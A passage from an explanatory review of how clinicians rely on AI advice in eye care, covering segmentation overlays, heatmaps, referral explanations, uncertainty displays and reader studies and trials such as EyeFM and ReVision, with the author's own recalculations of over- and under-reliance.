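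Without the overlay, optometrists accepted 95% of the AI's correct diagnoses (199 of 210) and 64% of its wrong ones (58 of 90). With it, they accepted 83% and 59%. Only the drop for correct diagnoses was statistically significant. The gap between the two rates shrank from 30 percentage points to 24, so the overlay did not make the optometrists better at telling correct diagnoses from wrong ones.

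### Two cases in which the overlay misled

Two cases account for 16 of the 25 correct answers lost. In the first, the eye was healthy and the AI diagnosed it as normal, but the overlay coloured small areas as epiretinal membrane, a thin layer of scar tissue on the surface of the retina. Seven of the 30 optometrists diagnosed an epiretinal membrane. The matched scan in the set without overlays had very similar areas, and 29 optometrists judged it normal.

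In the second case, the patient had dry macular degeneration, the slow form of the disease. The overlay marked possible pockets of fluid. Fluid can be a sign of the wet form, in which abnormal blood vessels leak under the retina. Eleven optometrists diagnosed the wet form, even though the AI diagnosis shown beside the scan was dry macular degeneration. In the matched case without an overlay, 29 of the 30 optometrists diagnosed the dry form.

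The two errors would have different consequences for referral. A trace of epiretinal membrane usually needs no treatment, but wet macular degeneration needs prompt treatment, so an optometrist who diagnoses it would normally refer the patient urgently. Carmichael and colleagues asked for a referral decision in each case, but they based their main analysis on diagnoses because the right referral depends partly on local rules. The overlay's effect on referrals is therefore less certain than its effect on diagnoses.

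The overlay and diagnosis conflicted because of how the developers trained the system. The people who labelled scans for the first part, which produces the overlay, had to mark every trace of a feature, however trivial. The second part, which produces the diagnosis, learned which traces matter from clinicians' diagnoses. The overlay therefore has a lower threshold than the diagnosis, and an optometrist who doesn't know this may treat every coloured patch as a clinical finding.

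A two-by-two table of reliance counts these answers as under-reliance, but the optometrists probably gave them because they relied too much on the coloured patches, which were another output of the same system. Their mistake was therefore closer to a commission error.

This may also explain why the optometrists rated their trust in the AI's outputs higher when they had seen overlays (P = 0.029), even though they agreed with its diagnoses less. They gave these ratings after each set of ten cases with AI. Carmichael and colleagues suggest that the overlays made the system seem more transparent. The optometrists may also have trusted the overlays while doubting the diagnoses, but a single rating can't distinguish trust in one from trust in the other. A clinic that used stated trust to choose between the two displays would have chosen the one with which its staff did worse.

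Optometrists with more experience in retina clinics trusted the AI less (P = 0.038), but their diagnoses were not significantly more accurate. In the corneal experiment, by contrast, specialists resisted wrong advice much better than their colleagues. All 30 optometrists worked at a specialist eye hospital, though, so the more and less experienced groups may have been too similar for a difference in accuracy to appear.

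### How many of the errors did the AI cause?

The 58 answers that repeated the AI's error may overstate automation bias, because the optometrists might have made many of the same mistakes alone. The best comparison is with the three matched cases in the set without AI. Apart from the two pairs described above, the article gives unaided answers only as a total for all ten cases, but even this total puts a limit on the share of the 58 errors that can be attributed to the AI.

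Unaided optometrists made 58 errors, including two on the healthy eye and one on the case of dry macular degeneration. Both cases were matched to ones that the AI diagnosed correctly, so at most 55 errors were on the three hard cases. Optometrists who saw the AI diagnosis made 65 errors on their three hard cases, so if the cases were well matched, the AI added at least 10 errors in 90 answers.

The true number is probably higher, because the unaided optometrists are unlikely to have made almost all their errors on three cases. If they made 11 errors on the seven easier cases, the same number as with the AI diagnosis, they made 47 on the hard ones, and the AI added 18. Unaided optometrists would then have been wrong about half the time on the hard cases, and the AI would have raised this to 72%, but most of those errors would have happened without it.

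These results depend on how well the sets of cases were matched for difficulty. Every optometrist saw the same ten cases in each format, and only the order of the sets varied. One slightly harder case in the AI set could produce 10 or even 18 extra errors, because 30 people answered it. The P values don't account for this because they reflect variation among optometrists, not among cases. When the researchers left out the three cases of epiretinal membrane, the difference between 81% and 75% was no longer significant.

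### A disputed reference standard

Carmichael and colleagues also question whether all the answers counted as wrong were actually wrong. In one case, an eye with a trace of epiretinal membrane, they regard both "normal" and "epiretinal membrane" as acceptable diagnoses, depending on whether the clinician reports everything detectable or only what matters clinically. In a second case, they think even a specialist could have diagnosed wet macular degeneration from the scan.

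Accepting those 18 answers raises agreement with the overlay from 204 to 222 out of 300, almost the same as the 224 for the AI diagnosis alone. The apparent harm from adding the overlay therefore depends almost entirely on how strictly two cases are marked. The lead of the unaided optometrists, who gave 242 correct answers, hardly changes.

The same doubt applies to the cases counted as AI errors. The ophthalmologist who set the reference standard had examined the patient, while the AI had only the scan. If the AI was right in some of these cases, optometrists who agreed with it were not over-relying on it. Using deliberately falsified advice reduces this problem, but the errors may not resemble those a real system makes.

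### Overlays in treatment decisions

The multicentre RAZORBILL study tested whether colouring OCT scans with AI segmentation helps doctors judge whether wet macular degeneration is still active. Doctors treat this disease with repeated injections into the eye and use OCT scans to decide when to give the next one. In *Impact of AI-enhanced three-dimensional OCT scans on disease activity assessment*, Kortuem, Zarranz-Ventura and colleagues (2026) report that adding the segmentation made no significant difference to doctors' assessments.

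The estimates for detecting active disease were 0.759 with the AI information and 0.772 without it (P = 0.229). The abstract calls these figures odds, but they fit the published odds ratio of 1.078 only if they are probabilities and the ratio compares scans without the AI information to scans with it. If so, the doctors did about one percentage point worse with the AI information, which could easily be chance.

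The doctors also disagreed with one another about as much with the AI information as without it. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.416 with it and 0.402 without. One possible reason is that they could already see the fluid but disagreed about how much of it counts as active disease, which colouring the fluid would not resolve.

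A fixed rule might make better use of AI segmentation than doctors who view it as an overlay. *Dual site external validation of artificial intelligence-enabled treatment monitoring* (2025) used segmentation to measure the change in fluid between 521 pairs of scans from two English eye services. The researchers classed the disease as active if the fluid had increased beyond a set volume. An independent reading centre agreed with 95.3% of the rule's "stable" classifications, compared with 81.6% for the assessments made during routine care. The researchers had optimised the volume thresholds, which may make the rule look more accurate than it is, and the patients and task differed from RAZORBILL's. Still, the two studies together suggest that segmentation can contain useful information that doctors do not use when they see it only as a coloured overlay.

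Overlays may do more for speed. *Co-Annotator* (Li, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) combined a heatmap trained on the eye movements of experts reading OCT scans with an AI-drafted description of the findings. Eight trainee ophthalmologists used both to distinguish eyes with wet macular degeneration from normal eyes. They made 40% more correct diagnoses per minute and spent 67% less time editing their comments, with no loss of accuracy. However, the trainees were already very accurate on this task, so there was little room for the AI to improve their accuracy or mislead them.

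The drafted text is harder to assess. In an earlier test, it increased the number of features that 11 trainees recorded per diseased eye from 2.3 to 5.8, and the trainees kept 83% of the AI's drafted terms. This is an agreement rate, so it doesn't show whether the trainees documented more thoroughly or accepted the drafts uncritically. In the Moorfields experiment, the extra findings led optometrists to the wrong diagnosis.

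Li and colleagues recommend letting clinicians look at the scan first and reveal the AI's marks afterwards. The trainees also preferred this order, and wanted the overlay to mark only two or three precise spots. Both changes could make trivial findings less distracting, but the experiments did not compare a sparse overlay with a full one.

### Heatmaps and boxes on fundus photographs

Google researchers had found a similar problem with healthy eyes. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) had ten ophthalmologists grade diabetic retinopathy on 1,796 fundus photographs. The ophthalmologists read some photographs unaided, some with the AI's probability for each grade, and some with the probabilities and a heatmap showing how much each part of the photograph had contributed to the AI's answer.

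Heatmaps raised accuracy for patients with retinopathy but lowered it for patients without it (P = 0.006), probably because a highlighted area suggests there is something to find. The effect on referrals was small because most of the extra errors fell below the usual referral threshold. For moderate or worse disease, specificity was 96.6% unaided, 96.1% with the probabilities and 95.5% with the heatmap. These figures correspond to 34, 39 and 45 false referrals per 1,000 patients without such disease.

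The corresponding sensitivities were 79.4%, 87.5% and 88.7%. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from showing the AI's answer rather than explaining it. An earlier abstract of the study, *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), reports some exceptions. Heatmaps gave additional help when the image quality was low, when the patient had retinopathy but the AI was unsure, and when the eye had advanced disease with signs that doctors often missed, such as laser scars.

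One response is to hide the heatmap when the AI finds no disease. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a Spanish system that circles suspicious areas only when its result is positive. This avoids marking an eye that the AI has correctly cleared, but it can't prevent the problem when the result is a false positive, which is when a grader most needs to doubt the AI.

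The highlighting has also improved. The heatmaps of 2019 came from a separate calculation on a finished model. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025) describes a model that scores each small patch of the photograph separately and then averages the scores. Boxes around the highest-scoring patches therefore mark the areas that contributed most to the result. On the model's test images, 94% of the highlighted regions contained lesions that clinicians had marked, compared with 66% for an older highlighting method applied to a standard model.

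Six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the article, used the model to look for any sign of diabetic retinopathy, including mild disease that would not normally need a referral. The researchers chose the images so that the model was right on 75% of them. The readers' accuracy was 61.1% unaided, 75.8% with the model's answer and confidence, and 78.6% with the boxes as well. On mild disease, accuracy was 48.3%, 61.7% and 73.3% respectively. The boxes also cut the average time per image from 15.9 seconds to 11.7.

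The boxes look most useful for mild disease, where the signs are tiny and a reader can check a marked spot quickly. But the improvement from 61.7% to 73.3% was not statistically significant (P = 0.13). The article reports a significant gain in accuracy from adding the boxes when the model was right (P < 0.0001). That gain is hard to reconcile with the overall scores, which differ by only about ten answers out of 360. The gain in speed is better established than any gain in accuracy from the boxes.

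When the model was wrong, the researchers found no significant change in readers' accuracy with either its answer alone or the boxes. They conclude that the model's errors did no harm, but the test was too small to be sure of that, with six readers and 15 wrongly classified images, or 90 answers in each format. Readers were faster with the boxes than with the answer alone when the model was wrong (P = 0.003), so the boxes did not prompt them to slow down and look again.

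Two clinicians then examined the boxes on 30 photographs that the model had confidently but wrongly classed as showing retinopathy. Most of the boxes contained real abnormalities, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, but not enough of them for a diagnosis. As with the Moorfields overlay, a grader who checks the marked spot will find something there, but that does not show that the AI's conclusion is correct.

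### Reasons for a glaucoma referral

An AI can also explain its output with measurements. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short*, Gomez, Breininger and colleagues (2024) tested this on referral decisions. They asked 87 optometrists whether patients should see a glaucoma specialist within 3 months, in 3 to 12 months, or not at present. The optometrists had each patient's visual field and OCT results, eye pressure, visual acuity, age and other details.

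Each optometrist judged 20 patients, five in each of four formats. The first five always came without AI. The other three formats, in random order, were an AI recommendation with no explanation, a recommendation with the three factors that had most influenced it, and a recommendation with a scorecard. The factors appeared as short phrases, such as a thin layer of nerve fibres, without showing how much each had contributed. The scorecard added or subtracted points for each measurement and showed where the total fell on a red, yellow and green scale.

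In each AI format, four recommendations were right and one was wrong. The researchers report how often optometrists agreed with the AI overall and how often they agreed when it was wrong, but not how often they accepted right advice. That follows from the other two figures:

acceptance of right advice = (5 × overall agreement − acceptance of wrong advice) ÷ 4

For the scorecard, overall agreement was 79% and acceptance of wrong advice was 85%, so acceptance of right advice was (5 × 0.79 − 0.85) ÷ 4, or about 78%. The table gives the results for all formats.

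| | No AI | AI, no explanation | AI and main factors | AI and scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct referral decisions | 51% | 58% | 60% | 62% |
| Right advice accepted (derived) | n/a | 71% | 75% | 78% |
| Wrong advice accepted | n/a | 77% | 92% | 85% |
| Referral too urgent | 49% | 42% | 40% | 38% |
| Referral not urgent enough | 27% | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Median time per patient | 35 seconds | 28 seconds | 33 seconds | 33 seconds |

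Optometrists made significantly better decisions with AI in every format, but the differences between formats were not significant. A person who always copied the AI would have scored 80%, far above any of the groups. The optometrists lost accuracy mainly by rejecting between 22% and 29% of the AI's correct recommendations.

In all three formats, participants accepted wrong advice at least as readily as right advice. The explanations did not help them tell the two apart. Listing the main factors raised acceptance of right advice by about 4 points and of wrong advice by 15. Only the increase for wrong advice was tested and found significant (P = 0.02). The scorecard raised acceptance of right advice by about 7 points and of wrong advice by about 8.

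The factors were probably a poor warning of AI errors because they would have looked reasonable whether the AI was right or wrong. If the AI lists a patient's thin nerve fibre layer as a factor, an optometrist who checks the OCT report will find that this is correct, even when the AI wrongly concludes that the patient needs urgent surgery. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) describes a related result from a large simulation of clinical decision support outside eye care. Written explanations led to severe over-reliance, and explanations were more useful when their correctness matched that of the advice.

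Optometrists who rejected wrong advice rarely made the correct decision themselves. With no explanation, optometrists were 58% accurate, which is an average of 2.90 correct decisions in five. Accepting correct advice accounts for 2.83 of these. The remaining 0.07 implies that about 7% of optometrists made the correct decision when the AI was wrong, although 23% rejected its advice. The same calculation gives about 2% with the main factors and zero with the scorecard. Rounding could shift each figure by around five percentage points.

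This is partly because the AI's errors were as large as the scale allowed. It recommended an urgent referral for someone who needed none, or the reverse. An optometrist who moved one step towards the right answer, from "within 3 months" to "3 to 12 months", was still wrong by the study's scoring. In a clinic, that change could still be useful because it would free an urgent appointment.

### How far the glaucoma results can be trusted

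Gomez and colleagues advise caution about the over-reliance figures because each optometrist saw only one wrong recommendation per format. The experiment included only four patients whom the AI misjudged, and each optometrist saw one of them without AI. The researchers chose patients whom both of their models had misjudged, and these patients may have been hard for people to assess too.

Three of the four errors were unnecessary urgent referrals, but even without AI, the optometrists chose too urgent a referral in 49% of the cases where that was possible. Many of those who accepted a false alarm might therefore have made the same decision alone, so the share of these decisions due to automation bias is unknown, as it is for the Moorfields optometrists.

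As a remedy, Gomez and colleagues suggest recording each clinician's unaided answer first, as in *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice*. In their own study, the cases without AI always came first, so some of the improvement from 51% to about 60% may have come from practice rather than from AI. The comparison between explanations doesn't have this problem, since the order of those formats was random.

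The reference standard was whether and when the patient had glaucoma surgery. Surgery is a reasonable marker of high risk, but a patient can need a referral without needing surgery. A specialist might control the disease with eye drops for years, and the study would count the optometrist's decision to refer that patient as wrong. Some of the decisions scored as too urgent may have been sensible.

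The AI was also less capable than its 80% score suggests. On a separate set of patients, the two models were right 77% and 71% of the time, and each identified only about a quarter of the patients who had surgery after 3 to 12 months. In the experiment, every group of five included one such patient whom the AI had classified correctly. Optometrists who used the models in practice would get much worse advice about these patients.

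As at Moorfields, the questionnaire answers reflected little of these problems. Stated trust was almost identical in the three AI formats, and 54% of the optometrists preferred the scorecard. They also thought they had used the AI's advice more with the scorecard than with the main factors, but they agreed with it at almost the same rate (79% and 78%).

### Showing how sure the AI is

In several of these experiments, clinicians could see how uncertain the AI was about each case. The Moorfields optometrists saw a bar chart of probabilities, the Google readers saw the AI's probability for each grade of retinopathy, and the ophthalmologists in the 2025 study saw a confidence figure. None of these experiments compared the same AI answer with and without the uncertainty information, so they can't isolate its effect.

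The ambiguous cases at Moorfields came closest to testing how optometrists respond to uncertainty in the AI's output. Two tall bars in the AI's bar chart mean its answer is uncertain, so an optometrist should rely more on the scan and less on the AI. But the reliance counts divide the outputs only into right and wrong, so they don't show whether optometrists treated uncertain answers differently.

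In a 2026 study outside eye care, *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed AI segmentations of spinal scans with and without a display of the AI's uncertainty. With the display, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and time per review fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Among junior physicians, trust rose from 2.8 to 3.7.

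This is as much a reason for caution as for encouragement. Displaying uncertainty should raise trust in good segmentations and lower it in poor ones. Higher average trust could simply mean that physicians find a system more trustworthy when it shows its uncertainty. Shorter reviews are an advantage only if the physicians still spent longer on the doubtful parts.

The uncertainty figure must also be accurate, and for retinal AI it often isn't. *Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of estimating uncertainty on more than 242,000 fundus photographs, covering diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration. The study used research models rather than commercial products and involved no clinicians. No method was best across all the diseases and models, and the methods that needed the most computing did not consistently beat the model's ordinary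 confidence score.

They measured calibration as the average gap between the model's stated probability and how often it was correct. For one general-purpose image model, the gap was about 5 percentage points for diabetic retinopathy, 17 for glaucoma and 26 for macular degeneration. A clinician who had learned from diabetic retinopathy cases that the software is right roughly 90% of the time when it reports 90% would be badly misled by the same figure for macular degeneration.

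Correcting the confidence figures for one disease can make them worse for another. The researchers ran the model on 20 slightly altered copies of each photograph and averaged the results. This reduced the gap for glaucoma from 17 points to 6 but increased it for diabetic retinopathy from 4.5 to 6.3. A developer would therefore have to check the confidence display separately for each disease, and again after changing the model.

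Jebeli and colleagues had more consistent results with conformal prediction, which replaces the single answer with a set of answers. The developer runs the model on a sample of cases with known diagnoses, then uses the model's errors to decide how large the set must be to include the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95%. When the only options are "refer" and "do not refer", an uncertain case gets both, which clearly signals that a person should decide.

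However, the 95% is an average over all patients, and it holds only if new patients resemble those in the sample. The rate could still be much lower for blurred photographs than for clear ones.

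## Trials and reader studies of clinicians working with accurate AI

Experiments with planted errors show how clinicians respond to wrong advice, but not how much harm results in practice, because the researchers choose how often the advice is wrong. Other studies give clinicians the unaltered output of a working system, so the advice is mostly right and the errors are ones the system really makes. These studies are a better guide to whether AI helps clinicians overall, but they measure over-reliance poorly because it can only appear in the few cases with wrong advice, and researchers often report one average for all cases.

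### How an average gain can hide over-reliance

The effect of AI advice on overall accuracy combines a gain and a loss:

change in accuracy = (share of cases where the AI is right × gain in those cases) − (share where it is wrong × loss in those cases)

If the AI is right in 95% of cases, the average loss when it is wrong would have to be 19 times the average gain when it is right for the two to cancel out.

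In this invented example, an optometrist sees 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have referable disease. The AI flags 180 of the 200 and misses 20. It clears 760 of the 800 patients without referable disease and wrongly flags the other 40.

| Invented example | Patients | Correct decisions without AI | Correct decisions with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, AI flags it | 180 | 150 | 174 |
| Disease, AI misses it | 20 | 12 | 5 |
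| No disease, AI clears the patient | 760 | 670 | 745 |
| No disease, AI flags the patient | 40 | 30 | 24 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 862 | 948 |

With AI, the optometrist's accuracy rises from 86.2% to 94.8%, and sensitivity rises from 81% to 89.5% as the number of missed patients falls from 38 to 21. But among the 20 patients whose disease the AI misses, the optometrist misses 15 with AI and 8 without it. A report that gave only accuracy, sensitivity and specificity would show all three improving and would not reveal these seven extra omission errors.

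The AI is still worth using in this clinic, since it prevents 24 misses and causes seven, but that balance depends on how often the AI fails. If the clinic switched to a cheaper camera and the AI then missed 60 of the 200 patients with disease, an optometrist who responded to its advice exactly as before would detect about 150 of the 200, compared with 153 without AI. The AI would no longer help to find disease, and the clinic could not have predicted this from the earlier average.

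### The EyeFM trial

The largest randomised test of AI advice in this group of studies involved EyeFM, a model trained on 14.5 million eye images and accompanying clinical text. *An eyecare foundation model for clinical assistance* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which took place at a single centre in China with 668 participants at high risk of retinal disease and 16 ophthalmologists. Half the ophthalmologists worked with EyeFM and half without.

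The ophthalmologists with EyeFM correctly diagnosed 92.2% of participants, compared with 75.4% for those without it. The figures for referral were 92.2% and 80.5%. The abstract calls these a "referral rate", which could mean the share of patients referred, but *The rise of multimodal foundation models in medicine and ophthalmology*, a commentary (Ashraf, Adams and colleagues, 2026), treats them as the accuracy of referral decisions. Referral improved less than diagnosis (11.7 percentage points compared with 16.8), probably because a doctor who names the wrong disease may still be right to refer the patient.

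This is good evidence that accurate AI can improve referral decisions. The patients were real, and the study had a separate control group, so practice can't explain the gain. However, each group had only eight doctors, each seeing about 42 patients, so a difference in skill between the groups could explain part of the result.

The trial's abstract does not report results separately for cases where EyeFM was right and cases where it was wrong. If the two groups of patients were about equal in size, doctors with EyeFM made about 26 wrong referral decisions and doctors without it made about 65. The 26 could include cases where doctors followed wrong advice, cases where they rejected right advice, or both. Ashraf and colleagues list the trial's limitations, including its single centre and short follow-up, but mention no data on what doctors did when EyeFM was wrong.

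They do describe an analysis, done after the trial, in which the ophthalmologists were better at confirming that an eye was normal and EyeFM was better at detecting abnormalities. Ideally, then, doctors would accept most of EyeFM's positive findings but rely on their own judgement for normal eyes. If they also accepted its false alarms, they would lose their advantage in recognising normal eyes. Splitting the referral errors into missed disease and unnecessary referrals, with and without EyeFM, would help to show which happened.

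Referral decisions were better in the EyeFM group, but most patients still did not follow the advice. At follow-up, 33.7% of patients in that group had complied, compared with 20.2% in the control group.

An earlier system from the same team, DeepDR-LLM (2024), produced a similar average gain among primary care doctors. The 2026 review *Multimodal natural language processing in ophthalmology* reports that it raised their accuracy in identifying referable diabetic retinopathy from 81.0% to 92.3%. That figure also combines cases where the system's advice was right with cases where it was wrong.

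### When doctors changed their minds

*Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a study in which 33 ophthalmologists each diagnosed 154 fundus photographs, choosing from 21 conditions, for a total of 5,082 readings. They gave their own diagnosis first. They then saw the five most likely diseases according to a model called ReVision, along with five likely abnormalities and a heatmap, and could change their answer.

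Overall accuracy rose from 58.4% to 73.2%. Trainees improved most, from 51.5% to 75.5%, and clinicians at every level of experience finished between 72% and 76%. Trainees changed 75.4% of the answers that conflicted with ReVision's top suggestion, and experts changed 42.6%. These rates include both good and bad changes, so they measure willingness to switch rather than over-reliance. Switching helped the trainees here because ReVision was usually right, but trainees were also the most easily misled by planted errors in the glaucoma experiment.

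Of the answers that doctors changed, 70.4% went from wrong to right and 6.3% from right to wrong. Of the answers they kept, 19.5% were errors that ReVision's advice could have corrected, and 3.5% were correct answers kept despite wrong advice.

Accuracy rose by 14.8 percentage points, or about 752 more correct readings. Corrections made up 70.4% of changed answers and new errors 6.3%, a net gain equal to 64.1% of changes. The doctors therefore changed about 1,170 answers (752 ÷ 0.641) and kept about 3,910. The table applies the published percentages to these totals and rounds to the nearest ten.

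| What the doctor did | Published percentage | Estimated readings |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a correct answer, AI right | 70.5% of kept answers | 2,760 |
| Kept an error the AI could have corrected | 19.5% of kept answers | 760 |
| Kept an error, AI also wrong | 6.5% of kept answers (the remainder) | 250 |
| Kept a correct answer, AI wrong | 3.5% of kept answers | 140 |
| Changed an error to the correct answer | 70.4% of changes | 830 |
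| Changed one error to another | 23.3% of changes | 270 |
| Changed a correct answer to an error | 6.3% of changes | 70 |

The estimates fit the published accuracy both before and after the advice, so they are probably close to the true counts.

The figure of 3.5% is low because doctors rarely had the chance to resist wrong advice. ReVision wrongly contradicted a correct answer in at most about 210 readings, and doctors kept their answer in 140 of these. If wrong advice caused all 70 changes from right to wrong, doctors gave up a correct answer in about a third of these cases, which is similar to the rate among general practitioners in Goddard's prescribing experiment. The 70 changes make up only about 1.5% of all readings, so they barely affect the average.

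Under-reliance was much more common. Doctors corrected about 830 errors but kept another 760, nearly half of those that ReVision's advice could have corrected. They missed roughly ten times as many correct answers by rejecting right advice as by following wrong advice. This ratio is uncertain because the article does not specify whether advice counted as right when the correct disease was in the list of five but not first. If it did, ReVision's top suggestion was wrong for some of the 760 errors, and the study overstates under-reliance.

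The doctors became more confident when ReVision agreed with them and less confident when it disagreed. A drop in confidence is a useful prompt to look again. But in about 250 readings, the doctor and ReVision were both wrong and the doctor kept their answer. Any rise in confidence in those readings would have been false reassurance.

ReVision would probably make more errors in ordinary use. The photographs came from the Beijing hospital whose specialists had written the reports used to train it, and the researchers excluded poor-quality images and eyes with more than one disease. They reported diagnoses but not referral decisions or reading times.

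### Clinicians who scored below their AI

Doctors who are not eye specialists may benefit most from AI. In *AI-Augmented Fundus Disease Screening by Non-Ophthalmologist Physicians* (Kim and Song, 2025), two endocrinologists, a rheumatologist and a surgeon read 500 fundus photographs unaided and then, after a six-week gap, with software called Brightics RA. The software gave a probability for each disease and highlighted suspicious areas. Accuracy rose from 82.8% to 91.1% according to the abstract, but from 43.9% to 64.7% according to the main table.

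The published error counts suggest that the abstract's figures count each yes-or-no judgement separately, while the lower figures appear to be the share of photographs that the doctors diagnosed correctly. Doctors made six judgements per photograph: whether the eye was normal, and whether it had each of five diseases. Counting these as 3,000 separate judgements per doctor gives about 83% correct without the software and 91% with it, which nearly matches the abstract. On this measure, a doctor who finds only one of two diseases in an eye still scores five out of six.

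This affects whether the doctors seem better or worse than the software, which the table lists as 84.5% accurate on its own. Kim and Song's 2025 preprint gives 91.1% for doctors using the software, which suggests that they outperformed it. In the published version, the doctors score 20 points below the software. If separate judgements are counted for both, the software alone scores about 93% and the doctors using it about 91%, so the doctors did slightly worse.

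A doctor who copied every output would score exactly the same as the software. A doctor who scores lower than the software must have rejected correct advice more often than they replaced wrong advice with a correct answer. This is evidence of under-reliance, but the same doctor may also have over-relied on the software by accepting most of its wrong advice.

The four doctors diagnosed 751 readings correctly only with the software and 189 correctly only without it, so about one in five of these changes was for the worse. Kim and Song do not report how many of the 189 followed wrong advice, and some may reflect inconsistency between two readings six weeks apart. The counts imply a net gain of 28 percentage points across 2,000 readings, which matches neither set of percentages. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size.

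The results for poor images are more worrying. The analysis classed 99 photographs as unreadable without AI. With the software, the doctors interpreted all of them, with 55.6% accuracy, according to the preprint. Kim and Song present this as a benefit, but in a screening programme an ungradable image normally leads to another photograph or an examination, and a patient who is misdiagnosed instead may get neither. The study did not measure reading time or completed referrals. Song, who helped set the reference standard, is also an inventor on the software's patent.

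Eye specialists can also score below the AI they are using. Chen, Keenan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Workflow, External Validation, and Development in Eye Disease Diagnosis*, asked 24 ophthalmologists, 13 of them retina specialists, to grade the severity of macular degeneration in 240 patients. Each graded every patient once alone and once with a model called DeepSeeNet. The researchers scored them with F1, which combines the share of true cases a reader finds with the share of the reader's positive calls that are right. With the model, the average score rose from 37.7 to 45.5 out of 100 and 23 of the 24 ophthalmologists improved, but the AI alone still outscored 19 of them.

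Late macular degeneration, which includes the wet form, was an exception. On this feature, 18 of the 24 ophthalmologists outscored the AI when they used it. They may have known when to overrule it, which would be a form of calibrated trust, or they may just have already been better at recognising late disease. Counting how often they changed their answers when using the AI would help to distinguish these explanations. The study's design would allow this, but Chen and colleagues report only scores for each condition, not changed answers or referral decisions.

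The benefit might also be smaller elsewhere, because the test patients came from the same long-running American study as the AI's training images. On patients from Singapore, the model working alone scored 39.0, down from 47.6. Clinicians who relied on it just as much there would receive wrong advice more often.

### Effects on time and referral

In the macular degeneration study, AI initially reduced the average time per patient by 10.3 seconds, from 39.8 seconds. The ophthalmologists then became faster without AI too, and the saving in later rounds was between 6.9 and 8.6 seconds. These averages don't show whether clinicians saved time by moving quickly through cases in which the AI was plainly right or by checking every case less carefully. Separate times for right and wrong advice would help to distinguish these explanations.

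*PAIR* (Fong, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied PathFinder, software built into an OCT machine that marks suspicious parts of a scan. Three clinicians who were not retina specialists used it to read scans of 202 patients. The researchers compared each reader's referral decisions, a main outcome, with the majority view of three retina specialists. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is complete. The three readers' kappas for referral were 0.68, 0.24 and 0.34.

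The low values do not necessarily mean poor referral decisions. The retina specialists agreed only moderately with one another (0.47). They also saw only the scans, whereas the readers using PathFinder knew each patient's vision and medical history as well. The reader with a kappa of 0.24 disagreed with the specialists mostly about patients who still saw well. Some of those disagreements may have been reasonable decisions not to refer, but others may have delayed care for early disease.

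All three readers used PathFinder for every patient, so the study can't show whether it changed their decisions. They took a median of under 20 seconds per scan, but they weren't timed without PathFinder. The study does show that confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy. Two readers were very confident in 98% and 96% of their diagnoses, yet one had the highest agreement with the reference diagnoses (0.78) and the other had the lowest (0.54). The less accurate of the two diagnosed a macular hole, a gap in the central retina, in 14 patients who had other conditions, which led to unnecessary referrals.

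The readers also made 30 false diagnoses in 13 of the 30 eyes that the specialists considered normal. If each reader gave one diagnosis per eye, a third of the 90 readings of normal eyes were wrong. The most common false diagnosis was epiretinal membrane, the same trivial finding that misled optometrists in the Moorfields overlay experiment. Fong and colleagues suggest that PathFinder picks up subtle signs that specialists would consider insignificant. They describe false positives as low because specificity exceeded 90% for each disease, but a normal eye can receive any of several wrong diagnoses, so the overall false-positive rate can be higher than the rate for any one disease.

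*Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues, 2025) directly recorded changes to referral plans in a study of written cases using AMIE, a conversational medical system from Google. Nine ophthalmologists, in groups of three, made 300 assessments of 100 cases. In each assessment, they wrote a list of possible diagnoses and a management plan, read AMIE's answer, and could then revise both. They changed the list in 32.3% of assessments. The article reports that they changed the plan in 38.2%, but it counts only 102 revised plans, which is 34% of the 300 assessments.

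In 39 of the revised plans, about 13% of all assessments, the doctor changed a referral or the involvement of other specialties. Often the doctor added a consultation, for example with a neurologist. The researchers sorted these changes by type but did not report how many were appropriate or whether AMIE's advice was right in those cases. They note that some doctors may have intended to refer the patient anyway and wrote it down only after seeing a fuller plan. The study reports no reading times.

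The share of cases in which doctors put the correct diagnosis first rose from 83.7% to about 87%. Residents, the most junior group, did not improve (90% before and 89% after), but they preferred AMIE's answers to a human expert's in 67% of blind comparisons. Consultants improved by four percentage points but preferred AMIE's answers in only 36%. Doctors' preference for AI answers was therefore a poor guide to whether they benefited. One participant said of wrong advice, "when the AI feels inappropriate, I start to doubt my own judgement."

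### What a trial needs to record

To detect over-reliance, investigators need to know what the AI advised for each patient, whether it was right, and what the clinician decided. In a randomised trial, they should also run the AI on the control group's images without showing anyone the output, so that they can compare the two groups' decisions in the cases the AI gets wrong. Of every 20 patients whose disease the AI missed, clinicians in the invented example would miss 15 with AI and 8 without it. Randomisation makes it unlikely that harder cases explain the gap.

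The reference standard must also cover patients whom both the clinician and the AI cleared, or at least a random sample of them. Otherwise, nobody will discover the disease that both missed. Investigators should record the diagnosis, the referral decision and its urgency, what clinicians do with ungradable images, and how long they spend on each case. They should report missed disease separately from unnecessary referrals. Asking clinicians for an unaided answer first in some cases would let investigators identify when a clinician changes their mind after seeing the AI's output.

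Such a trial would need to be large. In the invented example, a trial with 334 patients in each group, the same total as in the EyeFM trial, would include only about seven patients per group whose disease the AI missed. Clinicians would miss about five of them with AI and three without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need about 30 such patients per group, or about 1,500 patients per group overall. It would need more if clinicians differed widely in skill. Adding cases that the AI gets wrong would reduce the number needed, but the overall accuracy figure would no longer apply to ordinary practice.

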